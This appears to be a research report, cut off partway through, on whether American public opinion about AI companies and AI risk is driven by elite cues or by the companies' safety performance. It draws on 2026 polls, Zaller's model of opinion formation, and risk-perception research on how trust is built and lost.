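# Elite cues or safety performance: what drives public opinion about AI companies and AI risk

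## The question and how it can be tested

Americans are mostly wary of the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and of the harm their systems might do. Since 2023, about half of American adults have told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. It is much less clear why they are wary.

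One explanation of public opinion is that people judge AI companies by how they handle danger, so companies lose trust after accidents and gain it through good safeguards. Another is that most people lack the time and means to judge this themselves, and adopt the views of politicians, executives, scientists and journalists. A third is that opinion depends mostly on jobs, people's own experience of using AI, and a distrust of technology firms that predates ChatGPT. If the first explanation is right, the public should think better of a company that becomes safer. If the second is right, a careful company may gain nothing until a prominent person vouches for it, and a careless one may escape blame until one objects. Most of the research is American, and its findings may not hold elsewhere.

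### What people hold opinions about

Pollsters often ask only about "AI" in general, but a person may have different opinions about the danger from AI, AI companies as a group, and a particular company.

Catastrophic risk, the gravest part of the danger, is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released in September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which measures opinion of the companies as a group. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, but "businesses" is a broader category that includes every bank and retailer using the technology. Reputation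 rankings such as the Axios Harris Poll 100, which The Washington Times (2026) covered in May, measure opinion of particular companies.

A finding about people's fear of AI, their opinion of one AI company, or their trust in the industry is weak evidence about the other two. Someone may fear AI and still think well of a company whose chief executive warns about it. It is also possible to distrust the whole industry and regard extinction as science fiction. An accident at one firm could lower regard for that firm or for all its competitors too, or it could raise fear of the technology without lowering regard for any firm.

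Pollsters often sum up such opinions as net favourability, the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that in April 2026, 43% of registered voters had a favourable opinion of AI and 54% an unfavourable one, a net favourability of −11.

### Elites, cues, frames and safety performance

In this report, an elite is a person or organization whose public statements reach many people, such as a party leader, company head, prominent scientist, journalist, or campaign group. Examples include President Donald Trump and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

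An elite cue is a signal of a known elite's position, which people can adopt without weighing the issue themselves. For example, Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an article by the New Hampshire news site The Pulse of NH about an October 2026 poll. A supporter who hears that word can adopt Trump's position without knowing what the warnings were.

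A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others, whoever presents it. Describing AI as a race against foreign rivals is one frame, and describing it as a threat to wages is another. The choice of frame can matter a good deal because people's views of AI differ by topic. Voters in the Fox News poll thought that AI hurts privacy (63% to 13%) and job creation (56% to 21%), but slightly more thought it helps American competitiveness than hurts it (38% to 32%). Competitiveness was the only one of six topics on which they leaned in AI's favour, so a speaker who wants people to view the industry favourably has reason to talk about the race against foreign rivals. Cues and frames can both also raise an issue's salience, meaning how much people think about it, without changing anyone's opinion of it.

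Safety performance means a company's tests, safeguards, disclosures and incidents relating to serious danger from its AI, as distinct from what anyone says about them. After a White House meeting with technology leaders, Trump said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. His announcement was a cue, whereas safety performance is what each company does afterwards, such as holding back a model that fails a safety test for hacking ability.

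### Why cues and performance are hard to separate

The public learns about nearly all safety performance through elites. A person who uses a chatbot every day sees its wrong answers and refusals, but not the results of the company's tests for catastrophic risk or the accidents its engineers prevented.

"Rogue AI agents", systems that act on a computer by themselves and do things nobody authorised, formed the background to Quinnipiac's September survey. Hardly any respondents can have seen one misbehave. For them to hear of an incident, someone at the company had to notice it, the company or an insider had to disclose it, and a journalist had to decide it was news and give it a headline. A politician or a rival executive very likely then commented. Respondents' reactions to the incident are therefore also reactions to other people's accounts of it. If trust in the company fell the following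 week, the agent's behaviour, the headline or the politician's anger may have caused the fall.

Company performance also influences elite cues, since elites often speak up because a company has done something. Following an elite can also be a sensible way to judge performance. Someone who can't read a technical safety report learns something about the company from knowing that a respected scientist has read it and is alarmed. A person is following a cue if the same statement would have affected them differently coming from someone else.

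Two situations would help to tell the explanations apart. In the first, elite cues change but company conduct does not. For example, a party leader who praised AI companies in spring might attack them in autumn, though no company has altered its safeguards in between. If the leader's supporters then change their opinion, the cue is the likelier cause. In the second, a company adds or abandons a safeguard while elites keep saying what they said before. If opinion of that company still changes, its safety performance is the likelier cause.

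Real cases in which a company's conduct changes while elite cues stay the same are much harder to find, because conduct can't affect public opinion unless someone reports it. The closest substitute is a set of reports with the same author and tone but different facts, such as one inspector's grades for several companies on a fixed scale. Comparing audiences also helps. If people judge an incident on its merits, followers of rival politicians should shift their views in roughly the same direction, even if by different amounts. If each group moves towards its own leaders' positions, cues are the better explanation. Over time, this leads to party sorting, in which supporters of different parties come to hold different views on an issue.

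### What each type of evidence can show

A poll trend, which comes from asking new samples the same question over the years, shows whether opinion moved and roughly when, but little about why. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. In those months, OpenAI's newly released ChatGPT gained a mass audience, and leading scientists and company heads publicly warned that AI might lead to human extinction. Elite cues, experience with AI or fear for jobs could each explain the jump.

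Trends also carry sampling error, the gap between a sample's answers and those of the whole population that arises by luck of the draw. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √( d × p(1 − p) / n )

where n is the number of respondents, p the share who gave a certain answer, and d the design effect, a correction for the precision that pollsters lose when they weight a sample to match the population. For Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults with a design effect of 1.67, the formula gives about 3.5 points either way when p is one half. For the 157 political independents in that sample, with the same design effect, it gives about 10 points, so small movements within subgroups deserve little trust.

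An estimate of change between two surveys includes the error of both. Between February–March and June–July 2026, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States fell by 2.4 points in Annenberg's data, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 7.2 to a rise of 2.4, so there may have been no change. Opposition to new data centres (the buildings that house the computers AI runs on) in respondents' own area rose by 11.8 points, with an interval from 6.9 to 16.6. The rise is real, because the whole interval is above zero. Annenberg interviewed most of the same people both times, and their answers moved by about as much, so a different mix of respondents cannot explain it. The surveys don't show why people changed their minds.

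In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns respondents to read different texts. Half might read that a party leader dismisses AI warnings, while the other half read nothing about the leader. Random assignment lets the researcher attribute a difference in the answers to the text, within sampling error. With 1,000 respondents in two equal groups and no weighting, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, and reducing it to three requires more than 2,000 people per group. Lack of realism is a harder problem, because everyone assigned to the message receives it, usually with no rival message beside it, and answers minutes later. The result shows that a cue can move opinion, but its effect outside the survey depends on how many people hear it, who rebuts it, and how long the effect lasts.

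A vignette or conjoint experiment varies several features of a described company or policy at once. Respondents might compare two invented companies that differ at random in whether they publish their safety tests, whether they had a serious accident last year, and which politician supports them. The average over many such comparisons shows how much each feature matters when the others vary. This is the closest researchers can come to changing conduct while keeping the cues fixed. But respondents learn about the conduct from the researcher and have no reason to doubt it, so the design measures how people would weigh safety performance if they knew about it and believed it. It doesn't measure whether they ever hear about it. The weights also depend on which features the researcher includes, and an invented company has no history that could affect people's opinions of it.

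All of these methods depend on the wording of the questions. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), a review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, warns that results depend heavily on how researchers frame questions, draw samples and time their surveys. It also finds that the great majority of questions measure what people believe about AI. Far fewer measure what people feel or do, which can differ from what they say they believe. For example, someone who tells a pollster that AI companies are untrustworthy may still pay for a monthly subscription to an AI product.

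### American opinion in autumn 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the best single view of the level of American opinion. The research site Our World in Data published this comparison of five surveys in November. Roser included only probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random, and excluded opt-in panels, which anyone can join. As a warning about opt-in panels, he cited one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

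The five include the Pew, Gallup and Annenberg surveys, the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This Quinnipiac survey is the earlier one, from March, and has the same title as the September survey.

| Survey (2026) | What respondents judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
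| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Harm against good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Harm against good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

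Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, and Roser is right to find that consistency striking. It also crosses party lines, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited in Pew's survey. The size of the gap varies, though. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked people to weigh harm against good, but Gallup let them answer that the two are equal, and about half did. Negative answers are 16 points lower in Gallup's survey than in Quinnipiac's, and positive answers are 25 points lower. The surveys differ in other ways (Quinnipiac telephoned people and asked about their daily lives), so the middle answer may not account for all of this. Still, much of the enthusiasm in a two-way question seems to be mild, and disappears when people can choose a middle answer. A writer who wants Americans to look hostile can cite Gallup's ratio of four negative answers to every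 positive one rather than Quinnipiac's, which is well under two to one.

When Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately in March, 35% of respondents were excited and 80% were concerned, so at least 15% must have been both. On Pew's question, these people have to choose one or say they feel both equally.

Roser's title is a little too strong. He cites the 57% who called AI bad for society in an October poll, but in the same poll 50% said it is good for them personally and 49% said it is bad for them. He also reads Quinnipiac's 73% as showing that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival, but people can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely. The October poll asked a different question, how great the risk of human extinction from AI is, and 33% called it high, a figure as sound as Quinnipiac's.

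None of the five questions in the table is about AI companies. They describe the mood in which people hear about the companies, and people could view a particular company well or badly whatever that mood is.

### Other countries

Americans are unusually doubtful that their government can manage AI. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, presented in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest share was 81%, in Singapore. Across those countries, 59% said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, while 52% said the products make them nervous. Wording also affects the answers. When Pew asked Americans in 2025 about regulating AI "effectively" rather than "responsibly", 44% trusted their government to do it. Even so, a reassurance from officials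 may be much more persuasive in Singapore than in the United States, so an American experiment on cues from government is a poor guide to how Singaporeans would respond.

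## The view that people follow elites

Political scientists who think the public follows elites start from how little most people can know. A voter with a job and a family has no good reason to study monetary policy or the testing of AI models, since her vote will hardly ever decide anything. She can still form an often sensible opinion with almost no effort if she knows where someone she trusts stands.

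The effect can be large and fast. In late summer 1971, with inflation near 7%, President Richard Nixon announced wage and price controls on television, reversing his administration's policy. Commentators across the political spectrum praised the decision. A survey of political activists was under way at the time. *The mainstream and polarization effects*, a chapter of Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), reports that support for controls among Republican activists rose almost overnight from 37% to 82%. Democratic activists, who already tended to favour controls, hardly changed their views. Public support rose by about 10 points over the following weeks. The reasons Nixon gave in his speech may have convinced some of the activists, but few people abandon a long-held economic belief overnight because of an argument.

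War is a harder test of this view, because events can affect opinion as well as what leaders say about them. *In Time of War* (Berinsky 2009) compares casualties with partisan cues as influences on American support for wars from the Second World War to Iraq. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012), Zaller's reassessment of his own book twenty years on, reports that Berinsky's results largely favour cues, and that the opposite result would have been a major blow to Zaller's theory. This is the nearest thing to a precedent for AI companies. Deaths in a war are much easier to understand than a failed safety test, so if party leaders' positions outweigh deaths, they ought to outweigh failed tests.

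### How a message becomes an opinion

Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model, named for its three steps, is the standard account of how people come to follow elites. Magazinnik sets out the axioms behind these steps in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a lecture for an MIT course.

People first receive a message, meaning they come across it and understand it, and then accept or reject it. The more engaged they are with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. They tend to resist messages that conflict with their predispositions, meaning their standing loyalties and values, but they can do so only if they know enough to notice the conflict. For example, a Republican who doesn't realise that a proposal comes from Democrats has no partisan reason to reject it. Each message people accept leaves them with a consideration, which is a reason to lean one way or the other.

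In the last step, a person answering a poll averages the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed this step to explain why the same person often gives different answers to the same question at different times, and why trivial changes to a questionnaire can alter the results. We would expect both if most people have a mixture of considerations in mind and no finished opinion. The theory also implies that a headline on the morning of a survey can change someone's answer by reminding them of something they accepted months ago.

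The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the product of the first two steps:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received)

People who pay more attention to politics are more likely to receive a message from the other side but less likely to accept it. Suppose that people who pay little attention receive 20% of such messages and accept 90% of those, that moderately attentive people receive 60% and accept 60% of those, and that very attentive people receive 95% and accept 20% of those. The three groups then accept 18%, 36% and 19% of all such messages. Moderately attentive people are the easiest to persuade because they hear many of the messages and don't always notice who is speaking.

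### United and divided elites

The model makes different predictions depending on whether elites agree. Imagine a country with two parties of equal size, A and B, in which everyone starts with two considerations about an AI company, one that it is dangerous and one that it is safe. Asked which it is, each person says "dangerous" half the time. An attentive person receives nine out of every ten messages about the company, and an inattentive person two. (All the numbers are invented.)

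In the first case, leaders of both parties put out ten messages in total, all saying that the company is dangerous. Nobody has a partisan reason to resist, so everyone accepts 70% of the messages they receive. An attentive person gains 6.3 considerations, and the chance that she answers "dangerous" rises to (1 + 6.3) / (2 + 6.3), or 88%.

In the second case, A's leaders put out ten messages saying the company is dangerous, and B's leaders put out ten saying it is safe. People still accept 70% of the messages they receive from their own side. An attentive person accepts only 10% of those received from the other side, while an inattentive person, who often doesn't notice which side a message came from, accepts 60%. An attentive supporter of A therefore gains 6.3 considerations for "dangerous" and 0.9 for "safe". Her chance of answering "dangerous" is (1 + 6.3) / (2 + 7.2), or 79%.

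| Chance of answering "dangerous" | At the start | Leaders united | Leaders divided, supporter of A | Leaders divided, supporter of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 50% | 88% | 79% | 21% |
| Inattentive | 50% | 71% | 52% | 48% |

When leaders agree, supporters of both parties move the same way, and attentive people move furthest. Zaller calls this the mainstream effect. When leaders disagree, attentive supporters of the two parties end up 58 points apart, and inattentive ones only 4 points apart. *The RAS Model*, a later test of the theory, takes the same prediction from Zaller for any intense campaign between two equally visible messages. In the divided case the national figure stays at 50%, so a poll that published only the total would show no change.

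Zaller's best evidence that attentive partisans drift apart because of elite messages, and not because they have thought the matter through, comes from the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, highly informed liberals turned against the war while moderately informed liberals became more favourable to it. The flow of messages explains why people with the same values moved in opposite directions better than private reasoning does. The pro-war message was loud enough to reach almost everyone, while the antiwar message was new and at first reached only those who followed politics closely.

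The federal budget deficit is a simpler case. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem in 2007, under George W. Bush, but less likely to in 2011, under Barack Obama. Both differences were largest among the best informed, as the model predicts. Zaller concedes that the surveys contain no direct evidence of what messages people heard, but it is hard to see how independent reasoning about public debt would lead the parties' supporters to switch positions when the presidency changed hands.

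### Trump on both sides of an issue

A Republican who agrees with a Republican president on a conservative policy may be following him, or may just be conservative. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope separated these two explanations by using issues on which Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions during his first presidential campaign, including abortion, immigration, guns, health care, climate change and the minimum wage. They could therefore truthfully attribute either position to him.

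BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, an account from the researchers' own university, describes an experiment that randomly divided a representative sample of 1,300 Americans into three groups. One group answered questions about policy with no mention of Trump. The second group first read that Trump had taken the liberal position, for example that he supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour, and the third read that he had taken the conservative one. Many people moved towards the position attributed to him. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives, and people who knew little about politics moved the most. The most telling result is that conservatives moved readily in a liberal direction, which they should have resisted if ideology had governed their answers.

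The result for people with little knowledge seems to contradict the events of 1971, when activists changed their views most. Zaller's model explains both. Outside a survey, people who ignore the news seldom learn what the president has said. Barber and Pope told everybody Trump's position, including people who would not otherwise have heard it, and the least informed were then the least able to see that a liberal policy conflicted with their conservatism. A survey experiment of this kind will therefore exaggerate how much cues influence inattentive people in ordinary life.

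The experiment also gave respondents very little else to go on. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (John Bullock, 2011) reports two experiments in which people learned something about what a policy would do as well as where the parties stood. The information affected their attitudes at least as much as the cues did, and the cues did not stop them from thinking about the policy. Bullock grants that people rarely have even this much information, so defenders of cue theory can accept his result and say that it doesn't apply to actual electorates. Still, much of the power of cues seems to come from a shortage of other information, and may shrink if somebody supplies it.

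Ben Tappin, Berinsky and David Rand raised a related objection in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). They showed 4,531 American partisans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, sometimes along with the news that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often influenced people more than the arguments did, as Zaller would expect. But the arguments worked about as well with the contrary cue as without it. If an argument alone raised support for a policy by 4 points and the leader's opposition alone lowered it by 7, the two together would lower it by about 3. On a strict reading of cue theory, loyal partisans should have discounted the argument once they knew their leader rejected it. Instead, the two effects seem to have added together, so facts about an AI company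 could still influence people whose leader defends it.

### Praise and criticism of distant institutions

Most research on cues concerns policies, but an AI company is a remote and technical institution, so experiments on international organisations may be a better guide. In January 2015, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2020), in *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, surveyed almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about the United Nations, the European Union, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA).

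Respondents rated their confidence in each organisation from 0 to 10. A control group saw only the question. The others first read one sentence praising or criticising the organisation's procedure or performance, attributed to civil society organisations, the respondent's own government or the international organisation itself. The speaker, the topic and the choice of praise or criticism all varied at random. Sentences about procedure called the organisation highly democratic or highly undemocratic, while those about performance said it was doing a very good or very poor job of trying to solve the problems it faced.

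Dellmuth and Tallberg expected people to listen most to speakers who seemed impartial, and they were partly right. Praise from civil society organisations raised confidence in international organisations by 0.36 points compared with the control group. Praise from governments raised it about as much, which the researchers had not expected, since governments run international organisations and have a stake in them. An international organisation's praise of itself had no detectable effect, but confidence fell when it admitted to failings, because people more readily believe an organisation that speaks against its own interest.

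The researchers also report that criticism affects confidence more than praise does, but their reasons for expecting this are stronger than their evidence. People tend to be mildly optimistic, so bad news departs further from what they assumed. They also weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, process negative information more thoroughly and remember it for longer. In the experiment, criticism lowered confidence by an average of 0.277 points and praise raised it by 0.240. The reported test, with a t-statistic of 5.1, compares −0.277 with +0.240, which would differ even if praise and criticism had equally large effects. Comparing the sizes of the effects, using the standard error implied by the reported test, gives a t-statistic of about 0.4, where the usual threshold is roughly 2. For civil society organisations and governments, praise had the larger effect. The experiment does support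 the narrower claim that an institution gains little by praising itself and loses something by admitting faults.

Messages citing procedure and messages citing performance had almost the same effect. Dellmuth and Tallberg explain this by saying that people care about both, so either can be a reason to judge an organisation well or badly. A more sceptical reader could say that neither message contained any facts about the organisation, so respondents could react only to the speaker and the tone. Later work favours the first explanation. In the *Conclusion* to their book *Legitimacy Politics*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) report a conjoint experiment in Germany and the United States on invented organisations. How an organisation made decisions and how well it performed mattered more to people's confidence than how much authority it had or what its purpose was. People do care how an institution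 performs when they are given that information, but they will also accept someone else's judgement without it.

The results vary by country in ways that matter for AI. In the 2015 experiment, the American government was more persuasive than civil society organisations or the international bodies. Criticism from a government persuaded only people who identified with a party in that government. In separate experiments on party cues, the effects in the United States were concentrated among Democrats. The effects were weaker in Germany, where the two main parties had been governing together and held more similar positions. Political awareness, which is central to Zaller's model, mostly made no difference. This is weaker evidence against the model than it might seem, because every respondent in these experiments received the message.

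All of this assumes that people take their opinions from elites, which Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff dispute in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (2017). In five survey experiments, they found that cues from social peers changed people's views on foreign policy at least as much as cues from political elites did. Someone who believes in elite influence could reply that the peers may have got their views from elites, perhaps from a politician on television. The experiments can't settle this, because the researchers told participants what their peers thought, and that doesn't show where real peers get their opinions. Still, the result weakens the common inference that people who know little about a remote subject must be taking their opinions from elites.

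### Why cues work better on some issues

Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders tested elite cues on a range of international issues in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2017). They argue that a cue's effect depends on what each party's supporters already think. If the two groups hold similar views, a cue serves mainly as information, and an expert can move both in the same direction. If their views are already far apart, the speaker's party matters much more. A scientist might therefore persuade supporters of both parties about one danger, but only one party's supporters, or neither's, about another.

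Elite cues also have less effect on subjects that people have argued about for years, because many have already made up their minds. In the 2015 experiment, messages shifted confidence in the UN, the IMF and the WTO more often than in the EU or NAFTA. Dellmuth and Tallberg suspect that years of public dispute over European integration and American trade had left people with firmer opinions of the EU and NAFTA. Party polarisation is easy to confuse with long-running dispute, but it has the opposite effect, because supporters can easily see which line to follow when parties are far apart.

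Some opinions hardly respond to leaders. Zaller's main example is abortion. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that Americans' views on it were almost as stable over fifteen years as their party identification, which is among the most stable political attitudes. When the parties took opposing sides in the 1990s, well-informed partisans who cared little about abortion tended to adopt their party's position, while some of those who cared a lot changed party instead.

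Politicians adjust what they say to what they expect voters to want. President John F. Kennedy told a journalist in 1963 that America had no prospect of staying in Vietnam, but that he could not give up territory to the Communists and still win re-election. Polls at the time showed no strong public commitment to Vietnam. Kennedy was responding to what the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinion, the view that voters would hold at the next election after his opponents had attacked him. Zaller now thinks his book gave such cases too little weight. If leaders choose their cues partly by guessing what voters will want, some of the agreement that looks like voters following leaders exists because the leaders anticipated voters' views.

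### Voters who follow and still judge

Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) supports part of each side's view. When a voter agrees with her preferred candidate about a policy, she may have chosen the candidate for the policy or taken the policy from the candidate, and a single survey can't show which. Lenz therefore compared people's views before and after campaigns, wars, natural disasters, and economic booms and busts. Even when an issue became very prominent, voters rarely switched to the politician who agreed with them about it. More often, they had already picked a politician and then adopted that politician's view. But they did judge politicians on their performance in office.

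In the introduction to *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz describes a worst case for democracy, in which voters adopt their politicians' policy views and choose those politicians based on things like good looks or an overblown gaffe. American voters differ from that worst case because, as Lenz finds, they also judge politicians on performance.

The two parts of Lenz's result apply to different opinions about AI. Whether Congress should require safety tests is a policy question, and his evidence suggests that people will adopt the views of politicians they already like. Whether OpenAI is a responsible company is more like a judgment of a politician in office, and here his evidence suggests that people might look at results. The parallel is loose, because voters feel a recession directly but hardly any of them would notice a missing safeguard.

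Lenz's work also casts doubt on how much opinions acquired from leaders matter. Zaller considers it perhaps the most ironclad evidence yet that presidents and candidates can change their supporters' minds on major issues, but the same supporters give those opinions little weight when they vote: "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." Lenz studied only a few such cases over short periods, and people may come to hold a party's line more deeply with time. If they don't, a poll in which partisans repeat their leader's view of AI companies would be little help in predicting which products they will buy or which candidates they will support.

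### What this view predicts for AI

Elite cues should have a strong effect on public opinion about AI. The subject is technical, the companies are new to most people, and few Americans are likely to have fixed opinions of them. The American parties are also far enough apart for their supporters to tell which position to follow. If leaders of both parties condemn a company after an incident, supporters of both should think less of it. If the leaders disagree about who was to blame, their supporters' opinions should diverge, and the national average may barely change.

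If people follow elites, a company should gain little public confidence by announcing that it is safe, and more if an independent body or a trusted official says so. Admitting to a dangerous failure should reduce confidence somewhat, which gives a company that cares only about its reputation a reason not to disclose one. Experiments that show people messages about AI can test some of these predictions directly.

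Scientists may influence public opinion less than their prominence suggests. Zaller's 1992 book included a parable about an imaginary country, Purple Land, where science-minded experts originate the ideas that parties pass on to the public. He has since abandoned that account and now argues that activists and interest groups do more to put new issues on a party's agenda, as feminists and religious conservatives did with abortion. If he is right, a warning signed by famous researchers should have less lasting influence than a campaign group that wins a place in one of the parties. The group's influence would also very likely split the public along party lines.

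Elite cues should also have the most influence now, and less as people debate AI and make up their minds. So far, the two parties' supporters are only seven points apart in Pew's June survey. That gap should widen if Trump's dismissal of AI warnings reaches his supporters and no Republican they trust as much contradicts him. It should widen first among the people who follow politics most closely.

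## The view that people judge companies by how they handle danger

The case for safety performance starts from the premise that people can judge a company by its results without understanding its technology. They only have to notice that something went wrong and know which company was in charge. Few airline passengers could explain how a mechanic inspects an engine, but they know what a crash is and can find out which airline was flying the plane.

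Political scientists call the same habit in elections retrospective voting. Morris Fiorina argued in *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981) that voters can ignore the details of a president's economic policy if they know whether their own lives have got better or worse. Voters who know nothing about monetary policy still know what groceries cost, so if Fiorina is right, the public ignorance that cue theory depends on matters less than it seems to.

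The habit extends beyond the economy. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) cites earlier research in which voters turned against school board members when test scores fell, and against incumbents when soldiers died. This is compatible with Berinsky's finding that party cues outweigh casualties, because Berinsky measured support for a war, while people who vote against an incumbent are judging the person in charge of it. People may take their view of a war from their party and still hold the deaths against the president, the same split that Lenz found.

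There is much better evidence, though, that people react to harm than that they reward care. Achen and Bartels found that voters also punish incumbents for droughts and floods. Voters who blame a president for a lack of rain are reacting to harm, not judging how well he handled the danger. By the same reasoning, a careful AI company could lose its reputation through bad luck, while a lucky but careless one keeps its own.

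### Accidents as signals

The number of people hurt is a poor guide to how much an accident will alarm the public. The psychologist Paul Slovic explained in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that this is because people treat an accident as a signal of what else might happen. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little lasting alarm, because railways are familiar and one crash reveals little new about them. A small mishap at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause far more alarm if people take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control. In Slovic's surveys, people saw accidents as the strongest warnings when the technology inspired dread and seemed new or poorly understood.

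His main example was the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor's core melted in March 1979. The accident killed nobody, but it brought stricter regulation, public opposition and more expensive reactors to the whole nuclear industry.

By Slovic's criteria, small accidents involving AI should matter a great deal. The technology is new, few people understand it, and most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that it could threaten human survival. An AI agent that did something unauthorised but harmed nobody could still frighten people who saw it as an early case of something worse. But an accident's signal value depends on what people think it implies, and most will need help to work that out. An engineer might describe the same event as proof that the company's monitoring works. Slovic's account therefore explains why a minor incident can have a large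 effect, but it is also consistent with elites having a lot of influence over which incidents do.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In an experiment Slovic reported in 1993, people read 45 statements about how a nuclear power plant was managed and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in the managers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, re-analysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. The average statement of bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points, while the average statement of good news raised it by 3.07.

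Of the 19 negative statements, those about falsified records, drunk employees, the lack of an adequate emergency plan, a cover-up and lying to the government did the most damage to trust. A serious accident that the staff brought under control ranked almost last, just ahead of not giving to local charities. People seem to have cared more about what sort of managers ran the plant than about whether something had gone wrong.

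The good statements show that a company gets little credit when nothing goes wrong. Giving a local board the power to close the plant raised trust the most. Five years without problems ranked 14th of 26, and one year ranked 23rd.

Slovic's explanation is that bad events are specific and easy to notice, while a day of safe operation hardly seems like an event at all, and that people give more weight to bad news. But even someone with no such bias should lose trust faster than she gains it when accidents are rare. Suppose that careful companies have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and careless ones a 3% chance, and that she thinks a certain company is equally likely to be either. After n years without an accident, her odds that the company is careful are

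(0.99 / 0.97)ⁿ to 1

This gives a 50.5% probability that the company is careful after one quiet year and 52.5% after five. An accident in the first year would have cut it to 25%. The accident rates are invented, but any rare accident gives a similar result. The problem is worse for catastrophic risk, since never having caused a catastrophe is almost no evidence that a company is careful.

The asymmetry isn't universal, however. Eiser and White told participants that six good and six bad events had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, and good news did for pharmaceuticals. Eiser and White conclude that people more readily accept news that fits what they already believe. This may also explain why *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga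 and Pidgeon, 2004) found that bad news outweighed good among 396 people in Britain asked about genetically modified food, which many Britons already disliked. In two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) likewise found that people's reactions depended on their earlier trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad.

AI companies are in much the same position as the nuclear industry, since about three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Bad news about these companies should therefore reduce trust more than good news can restore it. A company that people already liked might be judged less harshly, at least for a first offence.

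Good news also raises trust more when it describes a general policy than when it describes a single event. Eiser and White sorted Slovic's statements into these two kinds and found that a good policy raised trust by 3.64 points on average and a good event by 2.50. In a second, smaller study on a shorter scale, good policies had about twice the effect of good events (1.69 points against 0.83) and as much effect as bad policies (1.68). An AI company that wants trust might therefore do better to adopt a binding rule, such as letting an outside body block a release, than to publicise one responsible decision. But participants had no reason to doubt that the policies existed, whereas the public may doubt that a company will keep its rule when doing so becomes expensive.

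### Shared values and past performance

The psychologists Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist distinguish trust from confidence. They define trust as reliance on someone who seems to share one's values or intentions, and confidence as reliance based on past performance, or on rules and institutions that constrain future performance. Someone might have confidence in an AI company's chatbot because it has worked well for a year, but not trust the company, because she thinks its owners care only about money. Either trust or confidence can lead people to cooperate, for example by buying a product or supporting a policy.

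In Earle and Siegrist's model, trust matters more than performance because people interpret information about a company's performance according to whether they already trust it. Someone who thinks the company's leaders share her values may see an accident as an honest mistake, while someone who thinks they don't may attribute a spotless record to luck or concealment.

Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management*, tested part of this model with postal surveys in Washington State and German-speaking Switzerland. Respondents read about officials managing an environmental hazard. The descriptions varied in whether the officials had followed a fair procedure and whether they had decided to tighten or loosen controls. In the model, a fair procedure counts as a kind of performance, while the decision shows what the officials value.

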